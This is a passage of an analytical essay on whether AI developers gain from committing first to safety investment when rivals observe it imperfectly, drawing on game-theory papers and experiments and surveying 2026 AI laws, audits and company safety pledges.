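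Each developer can now offer to be careful before the race starts. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and either the other developer or an institution can impose a penalty that slows down anyone who breaks it. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty. If A offers and B refuses, A cuts corners too and gets 38.5 instead of 0.6, so A loses only the expense of making the agreement by offering first. If B signs and then cheats, an institution's penalty can cut B's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is slower than a careful developer.

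Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. In much of the range where the conflict arises, the strategy that spreads is to sign an agreement, keep it, punish cheats, and cut corners against anyone who won't sign. But the penalties have to be effective. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign agreements they intend to break.

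Han and colleagues prefer this arrangement to penalties for every developer that cuts corners on safety. Such penalties also make developers careful when the risk is low, which in the model needlessly delays useful technology. Voluntary agreements leave developers free to take risks in that case, so a regulator doesn't need to know in advance how dangerous the technology is. But the model includes only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If accidents also hurt the public, developers would underestimate the danger and decline to sign agreements that everyone else needed. The argument for universal penalties would then be much stronger.

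A regulator could use the same device to limit speed. If a limit took effect only once every frontier developer had accepted it, the first to sign would lose nothing while it waited, and the order of signing wouldn't matter. But any developer could block the limit, and the one most likely to win the race would have the strongest reason to do so. In Gan's main case, with a 75% risk of catastrophe, even a developer certain to win would expect about 1.7 times as much from moving at a common pace with an equal chance of winning as from racing, so it should sign. With a 25% risk, it would expect about 40% less than from racing and should refuse. The only way to slow all three developers would then be a limit that didn't need its consent.

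## Does committing first still pay when rivals cannot see safety investment?

In the quantity example, committing to 60 units raises A's profit if B sees the commitment and lowers A's profit if B doesn't. Most rivals have partial information about each other. They test each other's models, read what the other publishes and hear rumours, and some of what they learn is wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage, rather than slightly reducing it.

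### Why a rival would ignore good evidence

In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose between S, the action they take in Stackelberg competition, and C, the action they take in Cournot competition. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | Leader 5, follower 2 | Leader 3, follower 1 |
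| **Leader plays C** | Leader 6, follower 3 | Leader 4, follower 4 |

If the leader and follower move simultaneously, the leader plays C, because C earns it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower, expecting this, plays C too, and both earn 4. If the follower sees the leader's action before moving, its best response is to copy it. The leader then earns 5 by committing to S and 4 by committing to C, so it commits to S.

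If the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and that signal is right 99% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. A follower who knew the leader would play S would treat any signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and earn 6 instead of 5.

If the leader is certain to play C, the follower dismisses a signal of S in the same way and always plays C. The leader then earns 4 from C and 3 from S, so it has no reason to switch. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random (a pure-strategy equilibrium), and its outcome is the same as in simultaneous play.

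Any chance of error would be enough, even one in a million, as long as every signal is possible after every action, because the follower can then dismiss any surprising signal as an error. In equilibrium each side correctly anticipates the other, so a follower that is sure of the leader's action learns nothing from the signal.

In the running example, B would sell 30 whatever its evidence showed, because it expected A to sell 60. A would then do best by selling 45. A faced the same temptation when it could cut back after B had moved, but here it can bind itself to 45 from the start without breaking a commitment, and B will attribute the evidence to error.

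### A leader that is only probably committed

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium, one in which players randomise, that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

Let the signal be wrong with probability ε. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. The follower plays S whenever the signal says S. A signal of C can arise in two ways. Either the leader played C and the signal was right, or the leader played S and the signal was wrong. Both have a probability of ε(1 − ε), so the follower thinks them equally likely. It would gain 1 by matching the leader's true action in either case, so it is indifferent, and it plays S with probability

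(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

This probability makes the leader indifferent between S and C as well, so neither player can do better by changing strategy. Because the leader occasionally plays C, the follower has reason to act on the signal.

The same calculation applies to the running example if A can sell only 60 or 40 and B only 30 or 40. In both games, the leader takes the leader's action with a probability equal to the signal's accuracy.

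| Accuracy of the signal | Leader's payoff in Bagwell's example | A's profit in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 4.99 | 1,797 |
| 90% | 4.88 | 1,760 |
| 80% | 4.67 | 1,680 |
| 75% | 4.50 | 1,600 |
| 70% | 4 | 1,600 |

As the signal becomes less accurate, the advantage of committing first shrinks gradually and then vanishes. In Bagwell's example, playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and persuading the follower to play S raises it by 2, so committing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the follower playing S by at least 50 percentage points. If the signal is 75% accurate, a follower that trusts it plays S 75% of the time when the leader plays S and 25% of the time when the leader plays C. The difference is exactly 50 points, so 75% is the lowest accuracy at which committing is worthwhile. Turocy computes the same limit. In the running example,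 the limit is 80%.

Bagwell's equilibrium, where both play C, still exists, and there is a third in which the leader rarely plays S. To choose among the three, Van Damme and Hurkens combined Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection with Harsanyi's later work. This method selects the equilibrium where the leader usually commits.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked instead where players would end up if they learned from experience. Most of their learning processes can lead to C, and many lead only to C. In one class of processes, where players tend to switch towards actions that do better and occasionally experiment, nearly everyone plays C in the long run if each role has more than 1/ε players (over 100 when the signal is 99% accurate). Only one process always favours the leader, and Oechssler and Schlag consider its assumptions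 about what players know somewhat unrealistic. Their result for small populations is inconclusive, so it provides little evidence about a handful of frontier developers.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that when players observe commitments with slight noise, games with more than two players generally still have an equilibrium close to at least one outcome of the game without noise. Exceptions arise when payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

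A mixed equilibrium requires only that rivals be unsure what safety budget a board has chosen, and they usually are. It can therefore apply even though it is hard to imagine a board setting its budget at random.

### Evidence that a rival can't explain away

Developers also know things about themselves that their rivals don't. In 1999, Giovanni Maggi adapted Bagwell's argument to firms that can choose any quantity, and most of his paper is about leaders with private information. A follower that doesn't know the leader's costs can't predict the leader's output with certainty, so even imperfect evidence of that output is useful.

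Suppose each unit is worth slightly more or less to A than its price, for reasons only A knows, such as the value of its users' data. These differences average zero, and B sees A's output with some error. If the differences and the errors both follow bell curves, B moves its estimate of A's output part of the way from what it expected towards what the evidence shows. Call that fraction λ. A then sells on average

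120/(3 − λ).

If B ignores the evidence, λ is 0 and A sells 40. If B trusts it completely, λ is 1 and A sells 60. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, a standard deviation of 1.5 in A's private value per unit is enough to make λ one half. A then sells 48 on average, B sells 36, and A earns about 1,728, which is nearly two thirds of the gain it would get from leading if B could see its choice perfectly. As the evidence improves, λ approaches 1 and A's profit approaches the full 1,800, without the sudden collapse in Bagwell's argument.

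Oechssler and Schlag cite work by Adolph showing that commitment also regains its value if players sometimes fail to carry out their plans. In Bagwell's example, the follower should believe the signal whenever the leader makes mistakes more often than the signal is wrong. If the signal is also right at least three quarters of the time, the leader commits to S.

The size of possible errors also matters. Bagwell assumed that any signal could follow any action, but some evidence is never far wrong. Suppose B's estimate of A's output is never off by more than 2 units. If A sells 60, B's estimate is at least 58, so B knows that A has sold at least 56. B's best response to 56 is 32, so B sells no more than 32 and A earns at least 1,680, compared with 1,600 from simultaneous play. This holds whatever B expected beforehand, because A could not have produced such a high estimate by selling 40.

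Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) prove a general version of this in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*. They consider equilibria in which firms respond sensibly even to evidence they didn't expect. If the largest possible error is small enough, the leader's expected profit in every equilibrium of this kind is at most slightly below what it would earn if rivals could see its choice exactly.

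Even then, A can't be certain to sell exactly 60. If B were sure of 60 and sold 30, A could sell 59 and earn about 29 more, and B would almost never see evidence that ruled out 60. Greinecker and colleagues therefore find that when errors are small, the leader's advantage survives only in equilibria that involve some randomness. Their result applies well to evidence such as a count of data centres, where an observer might be off by a few but not by half, and poorly to rumours.

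### When looking costs money

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) describes a 2004 model by Felix Várdy in which the follower can pay a fee to see the leader's action perfectly, and otherwise sees nothing. Commitment is worthless in every pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the fee. The follower is already sure what the leader did, so it won't pay to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to choose 60.

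Random choices can again preserve the leader's advantage if each firm has only two quantities to choose from. Suppose A can sell 60 or 40, B can sell 30 or 40, and looking costs B 10. In one equilibrium, A sells 60 nine times out of ten, and B pays to look half the time and otherwise sells 30. Looking gains B 100 if A has sold 40 and nothing if A has sold 60, so the average gain is 10, exactly the fee. A earns 1,800 on average from either quantity, as much as if B always watched for free.

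This way of preserving the first-mover advantage fails when A can choose to sell any amount. Whatever the chance that B looks, a single quantity then maximises A's expected profit, so A has no reason to randomise. B can work out that quantity without paying the fee, and both developers end up at 40. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower faces a small cost of looking, payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. The result covers competition on quantity, competition on price between firms with different products, and some indirect forms of commitment. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for example if they make mistakes but make those that would cost them more less often.

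Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think the loss of commitment is unlikely in practice. It requires a follower who is completely certain what the leader has done, and real firms are never that sure of each other's rationality, preferences or beliefs. A follower with doubts will spend some resources to check, which gives the leader a reason to commit.

They also study a follower that sees the leader's action perfectly or not at all, by chance, while the leader knows only the odds. In their two-action example, the leader is certain to commit if the follower can see at least three quarters of the time, and certain not to if it can see at most two thirds of the time. With the full range of quantities in the running example, the change is gradual. If B sees A's output with probability *q*, A sells

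120/(3 − *q*).

This has the same form as the result for private information. If B has a 50% chance of a clear view, A sells 48 and earns 1,728, and nobody has to randomise. An occasional clear view can therefore support a commitment better than constant evidence that is 99% accurate, because B can't dismiss what it has clearly seen as an error. B has to get this view for free, though, for instance through a leak or a published inspection, because it already expects 48 and would pay nothing to confirm it.

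B might prefer not to look even if looking were free, because its profit falls from 1,600 to 900 as the chance of a clear view rises from 0 to 1. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit the economist Abraham Neyman with the explanation that the follower loses because the leader knows it is informed, not because the information itself does harm. In a quantity market, B would therefore gain by convincing A that it isn't watching. In the price example, B would instead want A to know it is watching, because a follower earns more there than in simultaneous play.

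A follower may also be able to choose how closely it observes the leader. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* models a contest, such as a lawsuit, in which effort raises each side's chance of winning. The follower can pay for a more precise signal of the leader's effort, but perfect precision is prohibitively expensive. When the leader is the favourite, meaning it would be more likely to win if both sides moved at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which it chooses its effort at random and earns more than if the follower saw everything for free. Pelosse contrasts this with an earlier contest model by Morgan and Várdy, where the follower can buy only a complete view and commitment loses its value. Pelosse's model also has equilibria with the same outcome as simultaneous play, so partial visibility can give the leader an advantage but doesn't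 guarantee one. A race for a large AI prize resembles such a contest, and a developer that is already ahead might benefit from letting rivals learn something, but not everything, about its plans.

*Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (Bearman, 2023) finds a related pattern when one player sends a message and another must pay to read it. If the fee is small, many equilibria survive in slightly altered form, with the receiver reading only some of the time and the sender sometimes departing from the expected message. If the fee is too high, the receiver stops reading and these equilibria break down.

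### How people treat unreliable signals

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game very similar to his. If both players chose S, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. If both chose C, they earned 3.20 and 4.80. If the leader chose S and the follower chose C, they earned 1.60 and 0.80. If the leader chose C and the follower chose S, they earned 6.40 and 3.20.

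In the noisy versions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower decided while the envelope was sealed, then opened it to see the leader's true choice. Nobody played the same opponent twice.

| Signal accuracy | Rounds | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round | Both chose S, all rounds | Both chose C, all rounds |
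|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

When the noise was large, inexperienced leaders did behave somewhat as Bagwell predicted, and most started with C. But they moved towards S as they gained experience. With 1% noise, nearly all leaders were choosing S by the end, more than in the version without noise. Huck and Müller suspect that players who could see everything got bored, and that the envelopes kept the others interested.

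The followers' behavior explains most of this. In the noisy versions, they saw a signal of S 212 times and answered with C only 16 times, or 7.5%. When the leader's choice was fully visible, they answered S with C 10.4% of the time. They responded to the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice, and leaders learned that they could rely on this. Huck and Müller's later article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's claim among experienced players.

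These results also go against the learning processes that Oechssler and Schlag expected to end in C. They fit van Damme and Hurkens's prediction better, since the share of leaders choosing S in the last round is statistically compatible with the predicted 99% and 90%. But van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium also predicts that followers often disbelieve a signal of C, and few followers saw that signal once most leaders were choosing S, so there is little data to test this. The simpler explanation, that followers simply believe the signal, fits about as well.

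The students accepted the follower's role far more readily than those in the earlier Berlin experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann, where followers punished leaders. The payoffs probably explain the difference. Punishing a leader cost the follower very little in the earlier market, but here answering S with C cost the follower 1.60 of its 2.40 marks, and no pair of choices gave both players the same amount. Huck and Müller thought that in markets with more quantities to choose from, play might settle between the leader's outcome and the outcome when both move at once.

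Noise alone therefore seems to reduce the advantage of committing first less than Bagwell's argument implies. But the experimenters told the students exactly how reliable the signal was, and a developer judging a competitor's safety work has no such figure.

### Money, work and risk

A developer that says it invests heavily in safety could mean that it spends a lot of money, does a lot of work, or has greatly reduced the risk from its models. Rivals can see some of these much more accurately than others, and which one matters depends on why a rival would respond. No model discussed here includes all three, so what follows is an inference from the results on noisy commitment.

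Spending is the easiest form of safety investment to report. A developer can publish a safety budget and have an accountant confirm the total, but it can also relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. The budget can still work as a commitment if rivals know how much the developer can relabel. If the most it can relabel is 10 units, a published budget of 60 shows that it spent at least 50 on safety. As in the model by Greinecker and colleagues, a large commitment still works despite errors of limited size. But rivals seldom know the limit, because safety work and product improvement overlap.

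Safety work includes the hours, tests and computing power that a developer puts into safety. It matters most in a race, because computing power used for safety can't be used to improve capabilities, and rivals respond to that loss of speed. Rivals may see some of this work when the developer publishes research or test results, but they can't easily see what the developer left undone or what it is doing with its internal models.

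Customers and the public care about risk, and how accurately a rival can judge it depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose a precaution halves a chatbot's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1%. A rival that sends it 1,000 test questions can expect about 20 harmful answers without the precaution and 10 with it. If the rival treats 15 or more harmful answers as a sign that the precaution is missing, it will be right about nine times out of ten. This roughly matches the accuracy of the noisier signal in Huck and Müller's experiment and is above the limits in Bagwell's example and the running example.

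Suppose a different precaution halves the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% a year. A developer that takes it has a 90.4% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, compared with 81.7% for one that doesn't. If a rival initially thought it 50% likely that the developer had taken the precaution, ten years without a catastrophe would raise that estimate to only about 53%. In Bagwell's example, committing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good response by at least 50 percentage points. A clean record can't produce that increase here, because the precaution makes a clean record only about 9 points more likely.

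A developer can therefore benefit from committing first to fewer everyday failures even if nobody sees its safety budget, because rivals and customers can measure the results. A developer that wants credit for preventing catastrophes has to show what it spends or the safety work it does instead. A rival that fears a shared disaster wants to know how much safer the models are, and even an accurate published budget may not show this, because large sums can go on precautions that don't work.

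Whether developer A benefits from visible safety investment also depends on how its rival responds. A gains by showing precautions that the rival would match, but not by showing costs that would lead the rival to sell more. The case for making safety visible is therefore strongest when choices are strategic complements, meaning that when one developer does more, the other does too.

### A public law with private compliance

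Rivals can see a law more easily than a safety budget, so a regulator might restore a developer's ability to commit by requiring the safety investment that the developer can't credibly promise. But rivals who have read the law still don't know whether the developer obeys it.

Economists have studied this problem in work on delegation. The owner of a firm may gain by giving a manager aggressive instructions or a bonus for sales, because a rival that knows about the contract will back off. If the contract is private, the owner has a reason to write a different one. The rival expects this, so the threat no longer deters it. The problem's usual name comes from the title of a 1997 paper by Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai, "Unobserved Delegation". A government that passes a safety law is like an owner who publishes the manager's contract but lets nobody see whether the manager is paid according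 to it.

In that case, the rival needs to know how well the government enforces the law. Suppose A must again run the safety check that costs 12 per unit, and the fine for skipping it is 50 per unit sold. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the expected fine is only 5 per unit, so A skips the check. A then sells about 36.7 units and B sells about 41.7. If A obeyed, it would sell 32 and B would sell 44. Obeying would be cheaper than cheating if the fine were more than 120 per unit.

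B can work this out without seeing A's accounts or tests, as long as it knows the fine and the chance of detection. The law thus commits A to a cost of 12 per unit or the expected fine, whichever is lower. Bagwell's problem doesn't arise, because the law changes A's incentives, so B can predict what A will do instead of relying on evidence about A. A subsidy works the same way, but only if B can see that the government keeps paying it.

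But enforcement is often uncertain. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to pay the full 12 per unit for checks or to get away with paying nothing. B then responds to A's average output and sells 42.

| | B knows what A does | B is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| A complies and sells | 32 | 33 |
| A complies and earns | 1,024 | 1,089 |
| A doesn't comply and sells | 40 | 39 |
| A doesn't comply and earns | 1,600 | 1,521 |

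In a quantity market, competition gives developer A no practical reason to reveal whether it complies. If A complies, it gains 65 from the doubts of its rival B, because B produces less in case A is cheating. If A cheats, it would earn 79 more by letting B know, but it can hardly do so without alerting the regulator.

The incentives are different when developers compete on price. If B knows that A pays 12 per unit for checks, B expects A to charge more and raises its own price. In the price example, a compliant A earns about 2,367 if B is sure that A complies and about 2,339 if B thinks A is as likely to comply as not, so A now gains about 28 by proving that it complies.

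But a developer that skips the checks also wants B to believe that it complies. It earns 3,200 if B knows that it is cheating and about 3,232 if B is unsure, so it will claim to comply too. B therefore has no reason to believe a claim of compliance unless someone other than the developer can confirm it.

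## What do current AI rules bind developers to, and who can check?

The rules in force or scheduled in December 2026 give outsiders some ways to check on a developer, but these mostly show whether it has followed a safety plan it wrote itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules of this kind, under which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

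The European Union and three American states have binding rules for the most capable AI models. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December. Instead, President Trump and the heads of six companies have signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

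| Rule | Main requirements | Who it covers | Start | Largest penalty | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright policy; risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Providers selling in the EU; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A summary of training content |
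| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Same thresholds | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus an annual independent audit | Same thresholds | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar, plus a redacted audit report |
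| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator, a board committee | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | September 2026 | None | Whatever the companies choose to publish |

The EU's AI Act has by far the heaviest penalties. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. According to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the Code with American state bills, the Code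 asks for a report on each model that includes external evaluations and external security reviews.

Illinois's AI safety law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires developers to hire an auditor, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as going a significant step further than the other two states. California then passed two auditing laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, they dealt with who may check a developer rather than obliging it to hire an auditor. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models for developers that volunteered.

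The Accord also calls for outside checks. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

### Developers write their own standards

None of the state laws sets a minimum safety standard. A developer decides how to judge whether a model is dangerous and what to do if it is, publishes those decisions as its framework, and must then follow them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. The AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum standard, because the Commission can decide that a provider hasn't reduced a risk enough.

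AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three states, defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The drawback is that a developer with a demanding framework has more promises it could break than one with a vague framework. A state can fine a developer for breaking a promise but not for failing to make a demanding one, so a cautious developer may promise less than it intends to do.

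Most of the costs these laws impose, including the cost of the Illinois audit, are close to lump sums, so they are unlikely to change which developer leads. The laws also treat foreign and domestic sellers alike. For example, New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher.

The thresholds can still make burdens unequal. A rival that builds a comparable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not covered by the state laws, even if it has more customers. A developer's duties also increase suddenly when its revenue passes $500 million. The large frontier companies are so far above that threshold that none would shrink to avoid it.

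### Does any rule fix a safety budget?

None of these rules appears to set an amount or share of safety spending, or to tie a tariff to safety. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, specifies sums only for fines and thresholds. It also charges large developers a fee, which funds the law's administration rather than safety work. The Accord requires companies to have controls but doesn't specify how much they must spend on them.

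The actual rules therefore differ from the instruments in the theory. A regulator could charge 12 per unit or require developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, but none of these governments has done either. A company with a small safety budget can comply with a state framework law if its framework promises little.

US control of chip exports is the trade policy that affects frontier developers most directly. It limits the computing power that a foreign rival can buy, which restricts the rival's scale much as a cap on its sales would. But it doesn't depend on how safe anyone's models are, and it has not been a firm commitment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Less than a year later, the leaders of both parties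 in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A Chinese developer planning its data centres could not have relied on either policy lasting.

### How firmly do the rules bind?

A rule works as a commitment only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Schelling's house buyer could hold out because his $5,000 forfeit was more than the $4,000 he might otherwise have conceded. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The largest fine under the AI Act for that second company would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity might hurt more than the fine. Even so, a fine on the scale of the state penalties is unlikely to stop a developer from breaking a promise that has become very expensive to keep.

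Amendments cut the maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act by 90% before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Governor Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

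The EU has also postponed rules close to a deadline. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect that July moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The dates for the separate rules on general-purpose models did not change. Companies that had prepared early for the high-risk rules had already paid to do so, while those that had waited could put off the expense for at least another year. This gives companies more reason to wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

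Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could also override the states. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Illinois law. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The other sponsor had not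 yet agreed to the changes. A developer deciding in December 2026 whether to prepare for the first Illinois audit therefore can't be certain it will happen, although Trahan's proposal makes it more likely.

Company policies are even easier to change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

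The old pledge bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did, so honouring it could have made Anthropic the first to slow down. What the new policy requires depends on how far along its rivals are. If every developer adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

A law like Illinois's would not have prevented this change. A developer there may alter its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does prohibit abandoning a published promise in secret. This weak commitment has some value to a rival that is willing to go slowly only while others do, because the rival will soon learn that a promise has ended.

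### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The best-known promise of resources for AI safety shows what can go wrong without outside checks. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount, citing people familiar with its work. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the team's actual share at only 1% to 2%.

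These accounts suggest that OpenAI fell far short of its promise, but it is hard to tell by how much. The promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date, not a share of whatever it had later. Suppose a developer promises a team 20% of its 100 units of computing power, and its capacity then grows to 1,000 units. If an outsider hears only that the team got 2%, that could mean 2% of the current capacity, which is the full 20 units promised, or 2% of the original capacity, which is just 2 units.

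Rivals faced the same difficulty in 2023. They could read OpenAI's promise but could not see how it divided its computing power, and OpenAI faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The first public evidence came from insiders about ten months later. A rival that had matched the promise in the meantime would have been responding to an allocation of computing power that apparently never happened.

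A developer could now make such a promise easier to check by including it in the framework it publishes under state law. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would compare the promise with the developer's records, and the state could fine the developer for breaking it. Staff responsible for managing serious risks could also report the violation to the state, and the developer could not lawfully retaliate against them.

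The fine would still be far too small to deter a developer from breaking its promise. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on computing, cutting the safety team's share from 20% to 2% frees $900 million for other uses. The developer could also avoid the fine by removing the promise and publishing its reasons. So rivals could use the law to find out whether a spending promise is still in effect, but they wouldn't have much reason to expect it to last.

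### What auditors and rivals can see

The Illinois bill gives an auditor much better information than a rival developer has. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or copying and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

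The state and the public receive less.

| Information under the Illinois bill | What the state receives | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | The published versions | The published versions, with redactions |
| Annual audit | A redacted report | A redacted report and a short summary |
| Catastrophic risks from internal use of models | A summary, normally every three months | Nothing from the summary |
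| Critical safety incidents | A report within 72 hours | Anonymised information in yearly state reports from 2029 |

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why. Its split of computing power between safety and capabilities could well count as a trade secret. New York allows similar redactions in developers' model reports, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes.

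The audit can show whether a developer substantially followed its own framework, where it deviated, and whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. It can't show that the framework is strict enough, and it covers spending or speed only if the framework does. If a developer breaks a promise just after one audit, rivals may not learn of it for more than a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a long enough delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile.

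The public often hasn't seen the most capable models. The summaries of internal use let the state learn about those models before release, but they are confidential, so a rival developer can't use them to decide whether to keep its own promise. The rival can only rely on the state to act, and the bill lets the state fine a developer but not make it slow down.

Publishing everything wouldn't necessarily be better, because detailed safety reports could help rivals copy a developer's methods or attackers find its weaknesses. To coordinate during a race, a rival needs only a few facts, such as how much computing power a developer devotes to capabilities and whether its best internal model has passed an agreed level. An auditor could confirm those facts without releasing the rest. None of the state laws requires this, but two developers could write it into their contracts with an auditor they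 both trust.

Embedded evaluators could provide such facts sooner. These are outside experts who work inside a company and follow its models during development, rather than checking once a year. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. If the evaluators can see unreleased models, they could notice a change in the pace of development months before a rival could see the results in a product.

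The value of these evaluation arrangements to a rival depends on terms that each company can set for itself. A company might let an evaluator see everything but publish nothing. It could also end the arrangement, though that would at least warn rivals if the evaluator were free to announce it. The Accord's outside assessments have the same problem. If one company's evaluator tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks with its safeguards switched off, and another's tests only the version that customers use, good results from the two tests aren't comparable. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could fix this.

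Insurers could also check developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how they can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. Rivals could learn something about a developer's risk from a published premium without learning its secrets. But insurance also weakens a developer's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents, and insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers. The article argues for requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

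### Rewards instead of requirements

A government can also subsidize safety instead of requiring it. Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, whose credit led drug companies that already had money to spend it on rare diseases. Arbel argues that a safety credit could similarly redirect spending at wealthy AI companies and would face less political resistance than a mandate.

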